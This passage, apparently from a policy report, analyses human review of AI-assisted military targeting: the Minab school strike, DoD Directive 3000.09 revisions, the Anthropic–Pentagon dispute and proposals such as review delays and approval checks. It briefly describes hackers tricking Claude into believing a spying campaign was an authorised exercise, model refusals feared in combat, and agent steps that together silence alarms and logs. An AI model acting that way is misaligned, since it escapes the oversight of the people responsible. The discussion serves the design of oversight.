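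Several agencies normally verify a target. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, relaying The New York Times, names the Defense Intelligence Agency, Centcom and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images. But if every reviewer starts from the same old record, their agreement adds little, much as the second Patriot battery in 2003 may have repeated the first one's error. A new image would have been a more independent check, and staff could have ordered one weeks earlier because the building had stood in the same place for a decade.

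### The dispute over AI's role

Some people blamed AI soon after the strike, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called that speculation wrong and reported that its sources blamed humans. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to serious American targeting mistakes made years before the Pentagon used language models this way, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

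Bloomberg's account in September again gave AI a role, but a narrower one. Officials involved in the investigation said some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

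Both sides may be right. Maven did not create the error, because people had entered the wrong description in the database and left it there for years. The officials object that staff relied on Maven for a check that, by Palantir's account, it was not meant to perform. A more accurate model would not prevent this form of automation bias. Staff would have avoided it only if someone had told them plainly which checks the software did and which they had to do themselves.

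This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the targeting systems were already warning that records were old, staff had no obvious reason to wait for Maven to flag them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but did not carry over into Maven, or senior commanders saw them and more junior staff did not. The investigation presumably settled this. The remedy depends on whether the software failed to show the warnings or commanders overrode them.

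It is also unclear how the school became a target on the first day. According to the officials, the site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for day one. Software may therefore have helped move it up the list. As The New Indian Express points out, the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

The officials who described the investigation also named haste as a cause, alongside gaps in the intelligence, over-reliance on AI and cuts to civilian-protection staff. They did not say how much each contributed. UN investigators separately found that the United States failed to "do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

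### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon once had staff whose job was to look for civilians around a target. In 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Biden administration launched a programme to reduce civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that it called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

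Bloomberg's sources say that Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blame the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory.

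Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. That is plausible in general, but Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about this site. A team that mapped the area from recent images would have had a good chance of noticing a playground, but one that relied on the main database might have missed it.

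At an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person 125 eight-hour days and ten people 12.5 days, so even the old team would have needed to start early or review only the riskiest sites.

### Approval without time to verify

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A person can approve a target in seconds by reading the record, but verifying it requires finding out whether the record is true.

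The Minab strike partly supports what the witnesses said, since it went through a process with human reviewers and none of them stopped it. But more time alone might not have helped, because another ten minutes with the same outdated record would have taught a reviewer nothing about the school. A reviewer with the December 2025 image might have seen in less than a minute that something was wrong.

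Centcom has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it, and has already caught some anomalies this way. *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, an indirect account of another Bloomberg report on the Russian site 72news.ru, mentions dozens of changes to Maven and new public data on where civilians are.

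The Decoder describes a related check that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. It would take little effort and could cover every target on the list. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, it would add 25 hours of work. Someone would still have to hold the strike until the mismatch was resolved, and in February commanders reportedly approved strikes despite warnings. According to 72news.ru, some defence officials and experts still think a repeat of Minab is likely.

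### What faster processing could buy

The military argues that such software leaves people more time to think. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, General Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, says his command often left "a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. He favours AI in target selection because it processes large amounts of data faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process from AI that controls it.

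The argument is strongest for mobile targets. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, and the missile needs five minutes to reach it. If staff take 12 minutes to find the right unit and work out an attack, a commander has three minutes for review. If software does that work in ten seconds, the commander has almost 15. The commander can then ask for another drone image or check what is in the next building without delaying the attack.

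But a force can use the saved time for more targets. Before the war, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. That work includes judging how proposed targets fit the aims of an operation, which is different from checking whether the record of a building is still accurate. The reported shortage of time before the war suggests that little of the saved time went into such checks. In Lyngaas's account of a talk by Kurilla, more data also meant that more people were needed to review and approve targets. The Pentagon was cutting some of the staff who could have done that work.

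Striking more targets would produce more errors even if the software were no less accurate than the people it replaced. If one target in 1,000 is badly misidentified, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will make such a mistake about every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will make one about every day. One known case in Minab is not enough to estimate the real rate.

In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described software agents intended for this purpose and noted continuing concerns about their power and governance. There is little public evidence on how well such tools work. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

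An agent that can only offer options can take far fewer dangerous actions than one that can fire. A commander also needs to review only the chosen option, so fast agents need not overload reviewers as long as the number of strikes stays the same. Careful review can show whether the chosen attack is sound, but not whether the agents left out a safer option, such as waiting until a school day is over. To check for such omissions, staff could develop options by hand for a sample of targets, without seeing the agents' proposals, and compare the two sets.

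## United States rules on human judgment: exceptions, waivers and the 2026 revisions

During the war with Iran, Pentagon leaders said that people, not AI, made the lethal decisions. The department's main published rule on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires designers to leave room for human judgment and senior officials to review some weapons before troops receive them, but it leaves most decisions at the moment of firing to commanders. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive.

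### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This central phrase first appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept it.

This rule concerns design, and a commander can exercise the judgment well before the weapon fires, for example by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The phrase does not require approval of each engagement, because that would ban every such weapon, and the directive sets out how officials may approve them.

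Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. Some vagueness may be justified, because a crew facing a fast missile cannot give each shot the ten minutes that a planned strike might get. But without a minimum review time, it is hard to show that a commander who allows three seconds for a planned strike has broken the rule.

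A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. These limits resemble those on the jammer described earlier. Since 2023, the display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. If Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is right, the Patriot battalion's director lacked that knowledge when he ordered the launchers to ready.

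The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean never engaging targets, so the directive does not aim for the lowest possible risk.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before fielding, or operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

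Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check that realistic tests indicate it is reliable, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They assess the type of weapon and do not review individual targets.

A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially and the change goes beyond what officials originally approved. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, because developers often replace the models that run them. If officials treat a new model as a routine update, they can end up with a weapon that behaves quite differently from the one they reviewed.

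Many weapons never reach these officials. The table applies the 2023 definitions and exceptions to some invented examples.

| System | Senior approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that proposes targets and fires only at those an operator selects | No | It counts as semi-autonomous |
| A drone sent to attack one column of tanks that an operator chose | No | The column is a specific target group, so the drone is semi-autonomous |
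| A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley | Yes | A model of tank is only a class, so the drone selects its own targets |
| A supervised battery that intercepts missiles aimed at a staffed base | No | Supervised defence is an exception |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to jam | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is an exception |
| An agent that breaks into foreign servers | No | The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities |
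| Software like Maven that ranks targets for a headquarters | Probably not | The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons |

Supervised defence covers attacks that are time-critical or so numerous that they could overwhelm the defenders. The weapon may select only materiel (equipment) as its target, and an operator must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. These weapons are exempt because, as in the earlier example of the fast missile, waiting for review can do more harm than good. But Patriot is this kind of weapon, and its errors in 2003 killed three allied airmen. An aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with a crew inside. The exempt weapons still need testing, operator training and legal review, but Patriot's history suggests that all three are easy to do badly.

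The semi-autonomous category gives developers a reason to keep a human in the loop, because a weapon that fires only at targets an operator has selected avoids both rounds of senior approval. It loses this advantage if it also has a mode meant to let it select targets itself. However, the definition sets no minimum for how long the operator looks or what the operator must check, so a weapon still qualifies if its operator approves every proposal in two seconds.

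Because of the cyber exclusion, other rules govern the approval of hacking agents, chiefly the delegated authority that replaced Obama's process in 2018. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it also leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### What changed in 2023

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 text the first major update. Most of the structure stayed the same, but changes to the exceptions affect review.

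In 2012 the exception for supervised defence covered only staffed bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft. The 2023 version also covers weapons that are located away from a base but protect it over a network, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. When the weapon protects an uncrewed vessel, the attack no longer has to be time-critical or massive. A robot boat could therefore fire under supervision at a slowly approaching drone, using a weapon that had not received senior approval. The case for speed is weaker here than for a crewed ship, because waiting too long would put the boat at risk but no sailors.

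The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. The exception no longer contains this restriction. The removal may matter less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and so would normally need senior approval. But the old wording left less to interpretation, which matters because enemies are likely to jam the link.

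### Who can loosen the rules in wartime

Some of the directive's flexibility concerns which weapons a force may have, and some concerns how it fires them.

| Way to loosen review | Who can use it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver for urgent military need | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, at the request of one of four senior officials | Senior approval before development and fielding |
| Exception for supervised defence | Officials developing or buying a weapon that qualifies | Senior approval before development and fielding |
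| Automatic mode | Commanders, within the weapon's permitted uses and the rules of engagement | Approval of each shot |
| A new directive | The Defense Department | Any of these rules |

The three under secretaries involved in the reviews and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs may request a waiver. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, so a weapon issued to troops in an emergency might stay in service afterwards without being reviewed.

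A waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not remove the general requirement for human judgment or the testing requirements, because those are in other parts of the directive. The 2012 version stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits that statement, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to review the legality of weapons they buy or modify.

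A waiver also has no direct effect on firing. If a Patriot commander expects a mass attack and switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, the crew stops approving each launch. This is a large change in human review, but the commander needs no waiver because the directive already allows supervised defence of this kind. The limits come from the rules of engagement and from superiors, who in 2003 withdrew the batteries' authority to fire.

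Under the directive, commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside the exceptions without specific approval. Without that approval, for example, a commander could not take an automatic gun from a base's defences and send it forward to hunt enemy vehicles by itself.

In Gaza, loosening the rules for approving strikes shortened review more than loosening any other control. The United States could make a comparable change in one of its own campaigns without amending Directive 3000.09, as long as the software only recommended targets and people released the weapons.

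### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so the public knows about it only from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future says that humans initiate actions in current systems and predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

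This forecast does not authorise any unit to stop approving targets, but doctrine shapes what officers train for and what the services buy. If planners assume that people will only monitor, they have less reason to pay for the screens, links and staff that approval requires, and a later commander may no longer have enough time to approve targets.

The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. It adds material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff attributed the revision to a multi-year process, and it is unclear whether the war with Iran influenced the changes.

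A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both claims may be true of current practice even if the doctrine includes plans for something else. The first also depends on which decisions count as critical. The claim about targets is more useful because a single confirmed case could disprove it.

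### The order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) sets out in full. The memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a yearly review of the directive.

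The new directive must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". An agent can respect the chain of command without asking for approval before each action if a commander gave it the authority in advance.

Its definition of "controllability" supports the same reading. A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That describes supervision on the loop, but it applies to all national security systems, including office software, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon will write about weapons.

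By early December, three months after the deadline, there seemed to be no public report of a new directive. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the text quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never become public. The 2023 version still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it.

People disagree about what the new text should contain. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For review before action, the most useful update would be to the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, since it determines whether a hurried approval still counts as an operator's decision. The Pentagon could require evidence that operators with a realistic workload reject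 bad proposals.

Israel's published standard is more specific than the American directive about each person's role. The IDF's 2024 account of its targeting software, described earlier, gives an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each a separate step. The American directive assigns no such steps for individual targets, partly because it covers weapons, while the Israeli account covers software that recommends targets. Neither document sets a minimum time for review, and officers in Gaza described checks that lasted seconds. Listing the required steps makes a skipped one easier to identify, if anyone outside the unit can see what happened.

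### Treating delay as a risk

In late September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons, after a rise in unauthorised flights over American bases. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the version of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates drone defence.

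Waiting carries a risk, as the earlier formula for when review is worthwhile shows, and an official who blocks a jammer seldom has to answer for the drone that gets through. Recording the risk corrects this lack of accountability. But a record that counts only delays and denials gives officials a reason to approve. It would omit an official's one-day approval of a poorly tested jammer, even if the jammer later interfered with an airliner's navigation. The formula needs estimates of the losses from both delay and mistaken approval, and a fairer record would also include approvals that went wrong.

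The rule governs permission to have and use the equipment, not an operator's decision about a particular drone. A supervised gun that protects a base from drones probably falls under the exception for local defence, and a jammer probably falls under the one for non-lethal force. If so, neither would need the three officials' approval, and oversight would depend more on the ordinary reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up, which still include legal review. Under the corrected copy, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The September text had given that role to a deputy general counsel, and the Pentagon has not explained the change.

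### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth complained more broadly about slow procedures on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command would build and supply drones and robots for all the services.

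Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to give the President a proposed commander's name by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces, which concerns supply and does not settle who approves an attack.

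The effect on human review is likely to be indirect. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes related plans for the Army to speed up the fielding of several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", by fiscal 2028. If those weapons select their own targets for attack, each new type will need the two senior approvals. If operators select the targets, the weapons won't need those approvals, but large numbers of cheap drones could quickly occupy all the available operators. With 1,000 drones and 50 operators, each operator has 20 drones. If each drone proposes one target in the same ten minutes, the operator has 30 seconds per target.

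The President can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could write human responsibility for the use of force into law, and the Pentagon could not then remove it by revising a directive. Congress usually makes such changes through the annual defence bill. Some people want the law to include a minimum review time.

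Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 is the provision most closely related to the new command. It would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests. As National Law Review describes it, the section deals with organisation and does not decide who must approve an attack. The testing authority could still affect human review, because a command under pressure to field drones quickly would also test whether operators can supervise them. The Pentagon's independent testing office would therefore need to keep its role in setting the standards.

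In October, only the Senate's version included section 917. The section was apparently still undecided on 30 November, when the leaders of the Pentagon's project planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. They wrote that if Congress passed no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command can therefore go ahead in some form without a new law, which gives Congress less leverage to demand rules on human approval in return for its consent.

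### May a supplier insist on human approval?

Anthropic, whose Claude model helped Centcom prioritise targets in Iran, wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the company permit every use the Pentagon considered lawful. The weapons condition would in effect have required a person to decide on attacks wherever Claude helped to control a weapon, even where Directive 3000.09 does not require this.

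In March 2026, after months of talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. The company said AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

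The majority worried mainly that Claude would refuse a task at a bad moment. Anthropic had trained some of its limits into the model. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The court cited earlier refusals of government tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved those problems, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The judges still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

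Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not fit an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The majority decided only that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, which does not show that Claude would fail in combat. The fear is somewhat justified for air defence, because a crew with 28 seconds before impact cannot switch to another model if the first one refuses. It is less justified for planned attacks, where staff have time to find another way to do the work.

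A limit also carries different risks depending on whether it is written into a contract or trained into the model. With a contract clause, the military can plan around the forbidden use, and lawyers handle any dispute. A trained refusal could unexpectedly stop a lawful shot, because testing cannot reveal every case. A human check is more predictable when it is built into the software around the model, because the operator then knows in advance when approval is necessary. But the Pentagon controls that software and can remove the check, which is presumably why a supplier would want a written promise.

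Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". His argument is strong on democratic grounds, since nobody elected Anthropic and its staff cannot see the battlefield. Anthropic can reply that it knows the model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and that a military at war is under pressure to accept unreliable tools. Some commanders share part of the concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into lethal operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

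It is also unclear how far apart the two sides were in practice. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, Anthropic's condition would have blocked little that the department was then doing, and the argument was mostly about future weapons and who decides. The term "fully autonomous" is also open to dispute. Under the directive, a supervised air-defence battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, but a supplier might consider its supervisor enough human control.

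Anthropic based its October request for a rehearing on the warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

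A win would not give suppliers a right to require human approval. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy, although exceptions of up to a year are possible. A supplier could still refuse to sell, but the Pentagon could buy a model from a company that sets no such condition.

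## Proposals to keep human review at combat speed

U.S. rules call for human judgment over the use of force but don't specify how much time a person should have to exercise it. Four proposals are meant to protect that judgment: a legal minimum of five seconds, a mechanism that blocks high-stakes actions without approval, a rule that only irreversible actions wait for review, and human decisions made before the fighting starts. The papers support these proposals with argument and analogy, and none reports testing what it proposes.

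### Five seconds before a lethal shot

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She imagines an officer on a destroyer whose screen shows a target identified as a fast attack boat with 94% confidence. The officer can read the number but has no time to ask whether the radio signal the software picked up came from the boat in the image.

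The minimum review time would apply to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when the decision is not time-critical. Viteznik excludes defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which takes milliseconds to destroy a rocket aimed at a vehicle. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational reasons, much as the Pentagon can already waive senior approval of a weapon. They could also require longer reviews, such as when many civilians are present.

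Viteznik derives the number from two groups of studies. In the first, drivers took back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. In the second, on combat identification, people were noticeably worse at identifying targets when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Viteznik does not name the studies, so readers cannot check how many people took part or what they had to do.

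The driving result applies only partly to weapon operators. A driver looks at a real road to work out where the other cars are, while a weapon operator has to work out whether a symbol drawn by software is right. Five seconds may be enough to take in the symbol, but checking it usually means finding other information.

The combat result is less relevant because it comes from measuring the effect of old information, not of waiting. An operator who waits ten seconds in front of a live screen gets newer information. Viteznik's third piece of evidence, the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, relies on the disputed claim that the crew had less than ten seconds.

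There is better evidence that more time helps in general. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise several machines or work remotely. The time available was consistently one of the best predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience. This supports giving operators more time, but doesn't show that five seconds is the right amount.

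Viteznik addresses the objection that Chinese or Russian weapons without a delay would be faster. She replies that American systems already operate with slow data links, and that even the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems give their supervisors a few seconds. The delay matters little against a boat, which covers about 100 metres in five seconds at 40 knots.

It is less clear whom the five-second rule would restrain. The exclusions and the waiver lift it when seconds matter most, and five seconds is far too short when there is more time. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza would have met the standard. Viteznik answers that five seconds is a minimum that services and commanders can raise.

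The rule also guarantees only that time passes. If ten recommendations arrive together, their clocks run at the same time, and the operator can approve all ten after five seconds. A stricter version would start the clock for each target only when the operator opens it, which would limit one person to twelve approvals a minute.

### How people treat a machine's advice

A delay helps only if operators use it to question the machine's output. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes over-reliance on such output, more than autonomy itself, as the main danger of military AI.

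*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the question. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, within 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

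People changed their answer 23% of the time, and about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time. It did not test five seconds either.

Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could leave troops more trusting of algorithms than no course would.

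Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier participants who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

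Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the paper. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not prove that training works. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also not under fire when they were tested.

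Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although its advice was right no more often. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust. In service, that trust would be well calibrated only if the adviser really had been extensively tested, and a supplier has reasons to exaggerate the testing.

The experiment probably made participants look more independent than real operators would be, because they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a weapon's screen usually shows the machine's label from the start. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which finds that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. A console could copy the experiment by using a five-second delay to show the operator an unlabelled track and ask them to identify it before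 the machine's label appears.

### Holding the action until someone approves

The five-second rule does not specify what happens if the operator never answers. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes a check that would stop the action in that case. The check would sit outside the AI model, at the point where a decision becomes an action, and ideally rely on hardware that the system cannot control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a limited time and abort if it had not received the required authority by then.

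Oktenli cites as evidence the 2025 spying campaign in which hackers convinced Claude that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. An enemy who can shape what a model reads can often change what the model treats as permitted. A separate check that tests only for a valid approval is much harder to manipulate this way.

That independence has limits. A simple check can verify who gave permission, for which area and until when. But it needs sensor data to verify that the target is a missile, and an enemy who fools the radar may fool both the model and the check.

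Aborting does little harm in Oktenli's example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. If nobody approves a strike near a civilian site, the drone can keep circling and request approval again. An interceptor has only one chance. Suppose a ship's officer fails to answer 100 requests to intercept, and 99 of them concern real missiles. Aborting prevents one wrongful shot and lets 99 missiles through. If only 20 of the 100 are real, aborting prevents 80 wrongful shots and lets 20 missiles through. The right default depends on how likely a detected object is to be a real missile, as it did near Tehran in 2020.

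Oktenli would vary an agent's authority with the stakes, but he still wants a person to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm. Interception would fit his scheme better if that person could give authorisation in advance. A captain could permit interception in one sector for the next hour, much as commanders approve frequency bands and times for jamming. The check would then compare each shot with that permission, and would no longer block a shot because an officer was too busy to respond.

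The hold should also end early enough to leave another option. If it ends 20 seconds before impact, the ship can still launch decoys, but if it lasts until the last moment, the crew can only brace for the hit.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Reviewers would have more time for lethal decisions if they did not have to approve everything else. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends separating reversible from irreversible actions, and contained effects from uncontained ones. An agent might then patch a flaw in an isolated computer without approval, but a person would still have to approve a strike.

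The case for speed is strongest in network defence. The article cites the Zero Day Clock, in which security researchers track the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. If the first attack comes at random, an average of one day after disclosure, it will come before a four-hour review ends about 15% of the time. If the average is one hour, that rises to about 98%. The first attack may hit somebody else's network, so the risk to any one ship is lower.

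Whether an action is reversible depends on when it happens. An office can undo a bad patch overnight, but if a patch restarts a warship's fire-control computer, the four-minute restart can be fatal if a missile arrives before it finishes. Switching on a radar to gather more sensor data can reveal the ship's position to the enemy, which the crew cannot undo, yet Oktenli counts gathering sensor data as a low-stakes action, along with moving into a new position.

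Actions also get harder to undo as later actions build on them. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses a software component and then builds more code and tests around it. By the time a developer looks at the choice, changing it means redoing much of the work. The paper is a research plan for civilian software, but a military planning agent could similarly build a plan on an early assumption about where the enemy is.

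Sequences of actions are the most difficult part. Oktenli warns that steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. For example, a network agent might open a port to copy a patch, silence the alarm that the copying sets off, and restart the server that keeps the logs. A person could reverse each step within a minute, but together they would give an intruder a few minutes to enter unseen.

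A reviewer who sees one step at a time would approve all three. A rule about the state of the network would work better, such as one that forbids any extra open port while an alarm or log is off. Richard and colleagues describe methods that check such rules when a model's output becomes a command. However, someone has to think of the dangerous combination before they can write a rule against it.

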